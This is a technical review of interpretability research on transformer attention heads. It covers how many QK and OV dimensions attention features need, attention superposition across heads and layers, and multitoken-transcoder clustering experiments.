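On a single input, a head that attends to one token moves one vector from it. A single vector always lies along one direction, so counting directions this way always gives one. To get a more informative number, researchers need to count how many directions from a fixed list combine to make up the vector.

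Christensen and Smith (2025) give a clean example in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with one head per layer, on sequences in which a special marker token appears at a random position and again at the end. The model had to predict the token that followed the first marker. They then decomposed every weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trained the decomposition to use as few pieces as possible on each input.

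The second layer's query and key matrices needed one piece each. Its value matrix needed 11 pieces overall, of which about five were active at the copied token on any one input. Christensen and Smith think the value matrix needs several pieces because the head has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. Matching needs only one piece because the head always looks for a token that follows the marker. The feature therefore has a QK dimension of 1 and an OV dimension of up to 11.

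Similar counts exist for the query-key side. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) finds the smallest number of singular vectors needed to reconstruct a head's attention on a particular pair of tokens. The number is small when the features the head responds to are present and larger when they are absent. According to the paper, the low rank of the weights does not explain this.

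An attention feature's dimension is defined over all the inputs to which the feature applies. Counting directions on a single input can only give a lower number, or a misleading one if some of the listed directions are redundant.

### Skip-trigrams, induction and shared heads

A skip-trigram such as "keep … in mind" has QK and OV dimensions of 1 each, while general induction needs many directions for both.

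Suppose one head implements ten unrelated skip-trigrams, each with its own three tokens. Its QK and OV circuits each have rank 10. An induction head with ten directions for matching and ten for content has the same ranks, so we can't tell from the ranks whether a head contains ten small features or one large one.

The two heads differ in how matches and contents combine. In a skip-trigram, the key and the value both depend on the attended token being "keep", so each match always comes with its own content, and the head has 10 combinations of match and content. In induction, the key depends on the record of the previous token, while the value depends on the attended token itself. Any of the ten matches can therefore occur with any of the ten contents, which gives the induction head 100 combinations.

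### Days of the week

Some properties look like a single variable but need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) defines a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns d numbers to every input on which the feature is active. The paper calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of those numbers splits them into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts. Dog breed, with one direction per breed, has parts that never occur together.

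A circle can't be split in either way, because its two coordinates depend on each other however one rotates it. Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in SAE dictionaries by similarity and looked at what each group represented. In GPT-2 small they found circles for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century. In Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model, they found circles for days and months.

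Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. They then moved the representation of the starting day to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

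Few other groups of SAE directions were as clearly interpretable as those for the days, months and years. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. Engels and colleagues had to replace the strict definition of irreducibility with one that allows degrees, because real activations never satisfy the strict version exactly.

A two-dimensional feature may also be hard to distinguish from several one-dimensional features that occur together. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggests continuity as a criterion. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, one continuous feature is a more natural description than several separate ones. Engels and colleagues found something like this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on" a given day lies closer to the next day on the circle.

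*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defends the one-dimensional view. It takes small sets of SAE features, such as twelve related to months, and plots only how strongly each is active, ignoring their directions. Curved shapes still appear, so one-dimensional features with correlated activations can produce them. The researchers picked these sets by inspection, so the plots show that this can happen but don't measure how often it does.

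On either view, a head that copies the day of the week intact has to move at least two linear directions. The views differ on whether this is one feature with an OV dimension of 2 or several features, each with an OV dimension of 1.

### The character-count curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a behaviour in which heads compare two such curved representations. When text has a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line breaks. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this reliably by the third line for widths from 15 to 150 characters. To do so, it has to track how many characters the current line already contains.

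The model stores this count along a curve that spans several dimensions of the residual stream, although a straight line also predicts the count well, with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Changing the activations within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

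Three different numbers could be called the dimension of this representation. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, since a single number specifies a position along it. It occupies about six linear dimensions. A sparse dictionary describes it with ten features, two or three of which are active at a time.

Linear dimension is the relevant measure for attention, because a head reads and writes through linear maps. A head would need about six dimensions to move the whole curve, however many dictionary features represent it. Methods that allow each feature only one direction would tend to split such a curve into several features, possibly more than its linear dimension.

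The model uses the curve to detect that a line is almost full. Each newline token carries a similar curve that represents the width of the line it ended. Certain "boundary heads" form queries from the current character count and keys from the line width. Their QK circuits rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count matches a line width slightly greater than itself. The head therefore attends to the newline when few characters remain.

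A simplified version shows why this needs more than one dimension. Place the count c at angle θc on a circle and the width w at angle θw. If the QK circuit rotates by θε, the score is

cos(θ(w − ε) − θc) = cos θ(w − ε) cos θc + sin θ(w − ε) sin θc.

Within one turn of the circle, the score peaks when ε characters remain, at any line width. The right-hand side is a sum of two products, so the QK dimension is 2. Neither product is enough alone, because each peaks at particular counts and widths rather than at a particular difference between them. If the model stored both quantities along straight lines, the score would be proportional to c times w, which grows with the count instead of peaking when the line is nearly full. The model's actual curve uses more than two dimensions, which helps the model tell neighbouring counts apart.

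The output of each boundary head is almost one-dimensional. One head alone cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but heads in the same layer rotate by different amounts, and their summed outputs trace a two-dimensional curve that separates all the values. Each boundary head therefore has a QK dimension of at least 2 and an OV dimension of about 1. This is the reverse of the marker-based induction head, which had simple matching and rich content.

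There is some evidence of similar heads elsewhere. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) measured how far heads rotate ordered representations in open models including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Representations of bracket depth were already aligned, so heads rotated them very little, while those of indentation and table rows became aligned over successive layers. The 20 heads that rotated representations most on one task included between zero and eight of the top 20 on another, so few heads do this for every ordered quantity.

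### A penalty that splits skip-trigrams and keeps induction whole

Jermyn and colleagues wanted to rebuild an attention layer as a larger set of heads, each of which implements one attention feature. For that, they needed a measure of simplicity that gives separate skip-trigrams separate heads but keeps induction in one. They proposed to charge each head

[‖W_QK‖_* · ‖W_OV‖_*]^β, with β between 1/2 and 1.

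Here ‖W‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has a nuclear norm of 4. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) describes the nuclear norm as the tightest convex approximation of the rank. Unlike the rank, it changes gradually as a direction weakens, so it can be used in training.

Suppose k skip-trigrams use perpendicular directions and all have strength 1. If they share one head, each circuit has k singular values of 1, so both nuclear norms are k and the head's penalty is (k · k)^β = k^(2β). If each skip-trigram has its own head, each head's penalty is 1 and the total is k. Splitting them gives a lower total penalty when k^(2β) is greater than k, which requires β > 1/2.

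For an induction feature with N matching directions and M content directions, a single head that represents the whole feature has a penalty of (NM)^β. A rank-one head can handle only one matching direction and one content direction. Since any match can occur with any content, splitting the feature into rank-one heads requires one head for each combination, for a total penalty of NM. The single head has the lower penalty when β < 1.

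With β = 0.75, the costs for ten skip-trigrams and for induction with ten directions on each side are as follows.

| Behaviour | One shared head | Separate rank-one heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ten skip-trigrams | 31.6 | 10 |
| Induction, N = M = 10 | 31.6 | 100 |

The shared heads receive the same penalty because their circuits have the same singular values. Under the penalty, the two behaviours differ only in the number of small heads needed to replace the shared heads.

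The result also holds for partial splits. If each head handles g skip-trigrams, the total is k · g^(2β − 1), which is lowest when g = 1. If each induction head handles n matching and m content directions, the total is NM · (nm)^(β − 1), which is lowest when one head handles all the directions.

The strengths do not have to be equal either. Let skip-trigram i have strength s_i in the QK circuit and t_i in the OV circuit. One shared head has a penalty of (Σ s_i · Σ t_i)^β. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least (Σ √(s_i t_i))^(2β), which for β > 1/2 is at least Σ (s_i t_i)^β, the total penalty for separate heads. For induction, the rank-one heads have a total penalty of Σ s_n^β · Σ t_m^β, which for β < 1 is at least (Σ s_n · Σ t_m)^β, the penalty for one head.

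Keeping β below 1 also discourages duplicate heads, because replacing a head with c copies that each move 1/c of the content multiplies the penalty by c^(1 − β), which is greater than 1.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation for induction requires the QK and OV circuits to read mostly separate subspaces, as Jermyn and colleagues state. Otherwise, matches and contents would not vary independently, and fewer rank-one heads could be enough to replace the feature. The calculation for skip-trigrams assumes that the skip-trigrams do not interfere with each other, although sharing a head can cause errors such as "keep … in bay".

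The arithmetic also leaves out the softmax. If a head's output were score times content, multiplying out the two sums would give N × M terms, and a separate rank-one head could compute each term. But a real head exponentiates the whole score, and separate heads that each compute one query-key match cannot reproduce that, as the boundary head illustrates. For features with a high QK dimension, there may therefore be no equivalent set of rank-one heads, however many are used. The softmax also matters for skip-trigrams, because two attended tokens in the same text compete for weight only if they share a head.

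Computing singular values throughout training takes a lot of compute, but training can favour low rank without it. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that penalising the squared entries of two matrices leads to the same local minima as penalising the nuclear norm of their product, given the maximum rank that the product can have. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, which shrinks all weights and acts much like a penalty on their squares. Ordinary training therefore already favours low rank in both circuits of every head. In the Bayesian analysis in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), however, the nuclear-norm effect applies to large singular values, while the effect on small ones is closer to that of an ordinary squared penalty.

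Weight decay adds the two nuclear norms instead of multiplying them, which changes which arrangement it penalizes least. Under the same simplifications, the penalty for k skip-trigrams is 2k whether they share a head or not. The penalty for induction is N + M in one head and 2NM in rank-one heads. Weight decay therefore favors keeping induction together but doesn't favor separating skip-trigrams, so a trained model's own heads need not correspond to the units that Jermyn and colleagues wanted to find.

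### Does the penalty discover units or define them?

Jermyn and colleagues chose the range of β so that two familiar behaviours would come out as expected. Recovering those behaviours is therefore weak evidence that the penalty finds natural units. A better test would be whether it produces interpretable units for behaviours it wasn't designed around. They did train a replacement layer with the penalty and found some recognisable heads, but the results were messy.

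For behaviours between the two extremes, β can determine whether one feature or several is the better description. Suppose a behaviour has ten matching directions and ten content directions, but only 40 of the 100 combinations occur. Forty rank-one heads have a total penalty of 40. One shared head has a penalty of about 13 if β = 0.55, 32 if β = 0.75 and 79 if β = 0.95. The behaviour is therefore better described as one feature at the first two values and as 40 features at the third, although all three values are permitted.

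The penalty also conflicts with other reasonable criteria. Suppose a head copies the gender and number of a noun under a single condition. With β = 0.75, the penalty is 2^0.75, or about 1.7, for one head and 2 for two heads, so gender and number count as one feature. Under the definition from Engels and colleagues, they are separate features if they are statistically independent. The two criteria can also give different results for induction. If every token identity had its own perpendicular direction, the content would consist of parts that never occur together, so it would be split up under their definition. Under the penalty, it would remain one feature because the parts share the same matching rule.

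*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposes another approach, which is to group rank-one pieces of the weights that tend to be active together. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues developed an explicit clustering method based on how briefly one can describe which pieces are active. But they rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the pieces individually.

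Bushnaq and colleagues analysed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found a case where the number of features depends on the criterion used to define them. One query piece and one key piece, each active on more than 96% of tokens, produce much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. Removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention. A single match can favour nearby tokens because rotary embeddings make the score depend on distance. The heads appear to read largely different directions from the tokens they attend to, though Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak. This is one feature with a QK dimension of 1 and a large OV dimension if a shared condition defines a feature, but several smaller features if each head counts separately.

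He and colleagues avoid the choice by giving every unit exactly one direction of content, and the multitoken transcoders of Jermyn and colleagues do the same. Every feature then has an OV dimension of 1 by construction. To find out whether some of these features belong to a larger one, researchers have to look for groups of features that move information between the same tokens in the same way.

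## Whether one attention behaviour is spread over several heads

The head dimension limits an attention feature only if a single head implements the feature. Suppose two heads attend from position i to position j with weights A_ij and B_ij. Together they add

(A_ij W_OV,1 + B_ij W_OV,2) x_j

to the residual stream at position i. Each OV circuit has rank at most d_head, but the weighted sum can have rank 2 · d_head. Two 64-dimensional heads with the same attention pattern can therefore move 128 directions of content between the same two tokens. Heads that share W_V under grouped-query attention are an exception, because they all read the same directions.

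A second head does not always add dimensions. If both OV circuits read and write the same directions, their sum has the same rank as each one, and the second head may only make the attention pattern more precise. The dimension of a feature therefore depends on both how many heads it has and whether they carry different content.

### Distributed features and superposition

In attention superposition, a layer stores more attention features than it has heads, with each feature spread over several heads. But features can be spread over several heads even when the layer has enough heads for all of them.

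Suppose a layer has to move content u with attention pattern P and content w with pattern Q. The obvious arrangement gives each its own head. In another arrangement, head 1 has the pattern ½P + ½Q and moves 2w, while head 2 has the pattern P and moves u − w. The sum is the same:

(½P + ½Q) · 2w + P · (u − w) = Pu + Qw.

Here w passes through both heads, and neither head has the pattern Q. But there are only two features and two heads, and an analyst can recover Q exactly by doubling head 1's pattern and then subtracting head 2's.

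Bushnaq and colleagues call such a computation distributed. They use "superposition" only for a layer that implements more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across, which they say might not happen in general. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* similarly distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which one unit responds to several unrelated things. A network can have polysemantic units just because its features, though at right angles to each other, do not line up with its neurons or heads.

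A trained network may well end up with a mixed arrangement. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors, where the model has to track each factor in its own subspace. The task determines only the sum of the heads' contributions, so heads could specialise in one factor, combine to track one factor, or contribute to several at once. Which arrangement emerged depended on the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

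A single head can also have several behaviours without any superposition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting heads, describes an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated behaviours. It attends from one newline to an earlier one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the model reads as two tokens. The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. A head can write each behaviour in a different direction, so later layers can tell them apart without help from other heads. Later layers do need other neurons to tell apart the meanings of an MLP neuron, which writes in only one direction. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this head's behaviours are also spread over other heads.

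### The first toy model and its correction

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) presented the first toy model of attention superposition. The team trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. They focused on what they called OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, in which several present tokens attend to the same earlier token but require different completions. For example, one head cannot implement both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without the errors described earlier.

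When the data contained more incompatible skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the model spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. Anthropic interpreted this as superposition and warned that studying one head in isolation could be misleading.

Two months later, the team had worked out the algorithm in a simpler two-head model and was less sure of that interpretation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains that two heads can handle many OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with zero loss. For example, a model might have to learn that 0 … 1 leads to 4 and 0 … 2 leads to 5.

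- The promoting head always attends to the present token and raises the logit of that token's completion, as if a 0 had occurred earlier.
- The cancelling head attends to 0 if there is one, and its OV circuit then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the present token and writes the exact opposite of the promoting head's output.

With a boost of 10, chosen for illustration, the heads do the following.

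| Text | Promoting head | Cancelling head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 1 | attends to 1; token 4 gains 10 | attends to 0; no output | token 4 gains 10 |
| 3, 6, 1 | attends to 1; token 4 gains 10 | attends to 1; token 4 loses 10 | no change |
| 0, 3, 2 | attends to 2; token 5 gains 10 | attends to 0; no output | token 5 gains 10 |
| 3, 6, 2 | attends to 2; token 5 gains 10 | attends to 2; token 5 loses 10 | no change |

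The model keeps the completions separate because it reads them from the present token. The earlier 0 only switches off the cancellation. More skip-trigrams can be added without another head, since each needs only another entry in both OV circuits. The number of skip-trigrams was therefore a poor measure of how many separate computations the heads had to perform.

In trained models, the heads split the skip-trigrams between them rather than dividing the two roles this neatly. Anthropic was nevertheless no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space.

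In this algorithm, both heads write along the same directions with opposite signs. The second head only determines when the first head's output is cancelled, so it adds no dimensions of content.

### A task that one head could have solved

A toy model from outside Anthropic, published in August 2023, had a different kind of task. The attending token is always the same, but what the model should take from one earlier token depends on another earlier token. The input contains two signal tokens, each from 1 to 4, among irrelevant ones, and ends with a 0. At the 0, the model has to name the unordered pair of signals, which is one of ten possible pairs, including repeats such as 3 and 3.

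A one-layer model with two five-dimensional heads learned to do this perfectly. Each head attended to only one signal, chosen by a fixed order of priority. The order was 2, 3, 4, 1 for the first head and 1, 4, 3, 2 for the second.

Suppose the signals are 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there had been one, so it rules out the pair 2–3 and supports 1–3, 3–3 and 3–4. The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, and it supports 2–4, 3–4 and 4–4. The pair 3–4 is the only one that both heads support. Each head's output therefore depends on tokens it does not attend to, because the token it attends to carries information about the rest of the text.

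One head is enough to handle all ten pairs, although their spread over two heads may look like superposition. The head can attend equally to both signals, with an OV circuit that gives a score of 3 to the attended signal paired with itself and 2 to every other pair containing that signal. For the signals 3 and 4, the average score is 2 for the correct pair, 1.5 for 3–3 and 4–4, and at most 1 for the rest. For 3 and 3, the correct pair scores 3 and the others at most 2. This solution needs four dimensions, one for each signal, and the trained heads had five. The model still used two heads, so finding a behaviour in several heads does not show that the behaviour requires them.

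Two heads with only one dimension each also solved the task perfectly. Adding heads can therefore sometimes make up for a small head dimension, even when no single head has enough dimensions to keep all the signals apart.

### Five features in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic published the clearest toy example of superposition. It used five artificial attention features, each with a random sparse attention pattern and a fixed random OV matrix in which most entries were zero. A model with two heads had to reproduce the sum of what the five features moved, with negative entries set to zero. The model was given the five correct attention patterns and learned only a mixing matrix. The same mixing weights combined the five patterns into two patterns and the five OV matrices into two matrices.

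Let m_f be the pair of numbers that say how much of feature f goes into each head. Multiplying out the two heads' outputs gives

Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) × (the content of feature g, moved with the pattern of feature f).

Reproducing the target exactly, before the negative entries are removed, would require m_f · m_f = 1 for every feature and m_f · m_g = 0 for every two different features. Only two perpendicular vectors fit in a plane, so five features have to interfere. If the five vectors formed a regular pentagon, each would have a dot product of about 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the remaining two. The original toy models of superposition face the same trade-off, and Anthropic found that the geometry of the trained mixing matrices strongly resembled theirs.

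The team tended to see superposition only when the OV matrices were sparse. One plausible reason is that each unwanted term then affects only a few entries of the output, rather than all of them as with dense matrices, and setting negative entries to zero removes some of the error.

The model lacks the queries, keys and softmax that constrain a real head, and its mixed attention weights can be negative. Its OV matrices also have no rank limit, so it cannot show how heads share features when d_head is small. As in the cancellation model, spreading a feature adds no dimensions, because both heads have scaled copies of the same OV matrix.

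### The multitoken transcoder

Jermyn and colleagues developed the multitoken transcoder (MTC) to look for superposition in a real language model. An ordinary transcoder works on one position at a time, whereas an MTC takes the residual stream at every position of a text and predicts either what an attention layer adds to it or the residual stream after the whole layer. An MTC has three parts.

1. The encoder works like that of an SAE. At each source position j, it computes how active each feature f is, a_f(j) = σ(e_f · x_j + b_f), where e_f is the direction that the feature reads.
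2. The head-loading vector contains one weight ℓ_fh for each head h in the original layer. The feature's own attention pattern is the weighted sum of the heads' patterns, Σ_h ℓ_fh A^h_ij. The MTC uses this pattern to move the activations from the source positions to each destination i.
3. The decoder multiplies the amount that arrives at i by a direction d_f and adds up the results for all features.

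For example, suppose a feature for "keep" has an activation of 2 at that token and loadings of 0.6 and 0.4 on two heads. If these heads attend from "in" to "keep" with weights of 0.9 and 0.5, the amount that reaches "in" is 2 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 1.48.

The loading vector has one more entry, for an artificial head that always attends to the current token. This entry lets features stay at the same token, so an MTC can also imitate an MLP. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on active features. A second penalty, on negative inputs to the activation function, prevents features from becoming permanently inactive.

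The January 2024 toy model has the same form if one groups its output by feature. Each feature moves its content with a weighted sum of the two heads' patterns, and m_f is the feature's head-loading vector. Jermyn and colleagues therefore use how well MTCs perform as an indirect test of attention superposition.

Each MTC had 100,000 features and was trained on a single layer of an 18-layer transformer. Many features had clean, interpretable attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s or the first place where repetitive code broke its pattern. Another tracked negative sentiment that the text was about to reverse, and its output changed sign at the reversal.

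Features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction. Several of these features often had nearly identical loading vectors, as expected if they were parts of one behaviour with a larger OV dimension.

A common type of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. No single head can do this, because softmax weights are never negative. Jermyn and colleagues are unsure what these features are for, but suggest they might detect changes from one token to the next, much as an edge detector does in an image.

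### Restricting each feature to one head

Jermyn and colleagues then trained MTCs in which each feature could use only the head with the largest entry in its loading vector. These versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Their features also looked worse, attending much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated or did not fit the feature's usual pattern. The team called these results a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

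If training worked properly, the unrestricted version had to fit at least as well, because it can set all but one loading to zero. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its direction. Extra parameters alone are unlikely to explain the gap. In a model shaped like GPT-2 small, a feature's encoder and decoder directions contain 1,536 numbers, and 11 additional head loadings would increase that by less than 1%.

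Duplicate heads would not explain the gap either. If two heads had the same attention pattern, a feature could use either one alone with a larger loading. The restriction makes the result worse only where a mixture of different patterns works better than any single pattern.

But such a mixture does not require superposition. In the earlier example with two features and two heads, an unrestricted MTC can move w with one feature, whose loadings are 2 and −1. A restricted MTC needs two features for w, one per head, so the number of active features doubles whenever only w is present. Both features would also attend to positions in P unrelated to w. The layer would therefore reproduce both reported effects even though it has a head for every feature.

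Polysemantic heads could also have contributed to the unrelated attention. The encoder determines only which source tokens have a feature active, so a feature restricted to one head includes all of that head's attention to those tokens, even attention unrelated to the feature. Mixing in other heads can cancel some of this unwanted attention.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about the numbers. A hard choice of one head may be difficult to train, because the heads a feature isn't using get no direct signal for improvement. Blending features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in SAEs, could also lower the error here, and a loading vector allows more ways to blend them.

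An MTC can represent a feature only as a mixture of existing attention patterns, so it cannot test that assumption against alternatives. A useful control would be to train both versions on an artificial layer in which every behaviour has its own head. If the restricted version did almost as well there, the gap in the real model would be stronger evidence that features span heads. Testing for superposition in the strict sense would also require showing that the layer needs more independent attention patterns than it has heads.

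The comparison shows that assigning one head to each feature describes the tested layers poorly. It provides weaker evidence about why, and it does not show that any feature moves more content than one head can carry, because every MTC feature has an OV dimension of 1.

### Which heads contribute in other models

He and colleagues estimated how many heads contribute to each attention unit in Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 heads per layer. Their units learn their own attention patterns instead of mixing the existing ones. For each unit, they found the smallest number of original heads that together account for more than 90% of its output. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. These shares showed no clear trend across layers. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that only about 25% of units are spread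 over several heads.

One unit performs induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two heads in the same layer. Both heads perform induction in general, though one affects it much more than the other. This is good evidence that heads share such a behaviour, but the unit again moves only one direction.

The best evidence that heads combine to move more content comes from Bushnaq and colleagues, who found that several heads in one layer of a small model attend to recent tokens but seem to read mostly different directions. They suggest that this may let the model read more information than one head could. The heads' reading directions overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. This would be expected if the heads were not duplicating one another's content, but it does not show that later layers use everything the heads read.

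A second behaviour in the same layer, attention to earlier punctuation, brackets and newlines, also involves most of the heads. Some heads attend to such tokens only when they are nearby, and one attends to them from far away. A third behaviour, attention from a verb such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there", is much more concentrated. It occurs mainly in one head, with a smaller contribution from another.

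Researchers often find many heads that seem to do the same thing on a narrow set of inputs. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, treats this as some evidence for superposition. The evidence is weak, because the heads may be redundant or may behave differently on other text. Luger and colleagues examined a head that earlier work had identified as selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, its strongest examples contained no such questions, and it seemed to have a more general role in repeating relevant content from the context.

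### Features that span layers

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for features spread over heads in different layers, using attention value SAEs, which reconstruct the value vectors of several heads joined into one long vector. In an 18-layer model, they trained one SAE on the heads of layer 4, one on the heads of layer 10, and a third on the heads of both layers. They chose these layers because the clearest induction heads were there.

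To compare the joint SAE with the two separate ones, they added the separate SAEs' L0s together and divided the sum of their normalised errors by √2. By this measure, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features at the same error, or had an error about 0.3 lower at the same L0. The advantage held over a wide range of sparsity levels, and they considered it significant evidence of cross-layer representations.

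Whether √2 is the right divisor depends on how the errors are normalised. Joining two vectors of the same length doubles the squared error but multiplies the length by only √2. Dividing by √2 is therefore correct if the squared error is divided by the length. If it is divided by the squared length or the variance, the correct divisor is 2, and using √2 overstates the error of the separate SAEs by 41%. The divisor alone could then produce the whole gap of 0.3 only where the true error was above about 0.7.

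One reason to expect half the L0 is that the residual stream carries information forward, so a property present at a token in layer 4 is often still there in layer 10. If the heads in both layers read it, two separate SAEs use two active features to represent it, while a joint SAE uses one. If this happened with every property, the joint SAE would need exactly half as many active features.

That would be a real cross-layer representation, but not necessarily an attention feature spread over two layers. Value vectors contain what a head would move if it attended to a token, and they are the same whether or not the head attends to it. Two heads could have the same information available and send it to different places for unrelated reasons. Jermyn and colleagues also found that a cross-layer design for SAEs on attention outputs somewhat improved the tradeoff between error and sparsity. This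 result is more relevant to what heads actually move, though they called it only "some evidence".

### The search for a confirmed example

After these experiments, Jermyn and colleagues were more confident that superposition occurs across both heads and layers. In May 2026, Luger, Jermyn and colleagues still suspected that some features span several heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They also doubted whether the existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that happens in real heads.

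They describe two kinds of example that would be convincing. One is a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are considered together. The other is a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active.

By this standard, the boundary heads that detect the end of a line do not qualify as superposition, because each is interpretable by itself. But their almost one-dimensional outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve. A behaviour can therefore move information in more dimensions than any one of its heads does, even without a confirmed case of superposition.

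## Whether attention features fall into discrete classes of dimension

Each MTC feature moves a single direction of content, so an MTC cannot directly show an attention feature's OV dimension. Jermyn and colleagues looked for it indirectly by counting how many MTC features share an attention pattern. This is the main test so far of whether attention features fall into discrete classes of OV dimension, and it found no sign that they do. But the method could miss two classes even if they existed.

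### From two examples to a prediction

A skip-trigram has one OV dimension, while induction has many. If nearly every attention feature resembles one of these two, the features' OV dimensions should cluster around one and around some much larger number, with little in between.

The two examples show that OV dimension varies, but not that intermediate values are rare. Skip-trigrams and induction are well known partly because researchers could find them in attention-only models with one or two layers, so they may not be typical of what larger models do.

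Testing the idea with an MTC requires several more assumptions:

- An attention feature with an OV dimension of M appears as about M features in the MTC.
- Those M features have nearly the same head-loading vector, because they move content between the same tokens.
- Unrelated attention features have different head-loading vectors.
- A clustering algorithm can recover the resulting groups.

If all of these conditions hold, the number of MTC features in a cluster roughly equals the OV dimension of one attention feature. Jermyn and colleagues therefore expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams and similar behaviours, and fewer but larger ones for induction and other copying.

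A smooth distribution can also have many small clusters and few large ones. A gap between the small and large clusters, or a second peak at large sizes, would support the hypothesis.

### The clustering experiment

Jermyn and colleagues already knew that induction features had similar head-loading vectors, and they then found other clusters that made sense. Features in one cluster identified the current token's position in a sentence or clause. Another cluster probably helped to predict delimiters, and a third performed induction in computer code. They reasoned that features with the same loadings share an attention pattern and so must differ in what information they move. Such a cluster could be a single attention feature with several OV dimensions.

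They measured cluster sizes with k-means, which divides vectors into k groups, where the researcher chooses k. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

When the loading vectors of an MTC trained on one layer were clustered with k-means, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no sign of two separate populations. This held for values of k spanning many orders of magnitude.

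In a power law, multiplying the cluster size by a given number always reduces the number of clusters by the same proportion. If clusters of 40 features are a quarter as common as clusters of 10, then clusters of 160 are a quarter as common as clusters of 40. The distribution is a straight line on logarithmic axes and has no typical size. Two populations would normally show up as a bump or a dip in the line.

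Jermyn and colleagues suggest that OV dimension may vary continuously. Some induction features might move large parts of the residual stream and others smaller parts. There might also be generalised skip-trigrams that move more than one dimension.

### The repeat on two layers

An MTC trained on one layer captures only part of any attention feature that spans several layers, which could blur the boundaries between clusters. To check for this, Jermyn and colleagues repeated the analysis with a value SAE trained on two layers together.

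A value SAE has no head-loading vectors, but each feature's decoder vector has one section per head, so the length of each section served as the feature's loading on that head. For example, a feature whose sections have lengths of 0.8 and 0.6 for two heads, and zero for the rest, has loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on those two heads. The resulting clusters looked very similar to those from the MTC, and their sizes again followed a power law, with no discrete populations.

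The agreement is some evidence because the two tools learn different things, but this difference also makes the second result harder to interpret. Value vectors do not depend on where the heads attend, so two SAE features can have the same loadings without ever moving between the same tokens. The power law could reflect how sparse dictionaries divide up the properties of text in general, which would affect an MTC as well. Two layers are also a small part of an 18-layer model, so features spread over other layers could still be blurred.

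Jermyn and colleagues present this work as preliminary, comparable to something shared at a lab meeting, and their confidence in the conclusion varies. They write in a footnote that they see "a continuous spectrum", in the discussion of the experiment that behaviours "might form more of a continuum", and in the conclusion that they have "updated away from" discrete families. The last two statements are more cautious and fit the evidence better, because the experiments failed to find classes but did not measure any feature's OV dimension.

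### What the size of a cluster measures

The average cluster size depends on k. Jermyn and colleagues' MTCs had 100,000 features, so with k = 100 the average cluster has 1,000 features, almost eight times the rank of a 128-dimensional head, and with k = 10,000 it has 10. Sizes could equal dimensions only if k happened to match the number of attention features, which nobody knows, so only the shape of the size distribution can be informative.

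Even with the right k, a cluster can contain many more features than dimensions. A head can use superposition to move thousands of sparse properties through 64 dimensions, and a large dictionary may give each property its own feature. He et al. found attention units that perform induction only for "ve", for last names, for abbreviations or for Italian text. A thousand such units could all write to directions in the same 64-dimensional space.

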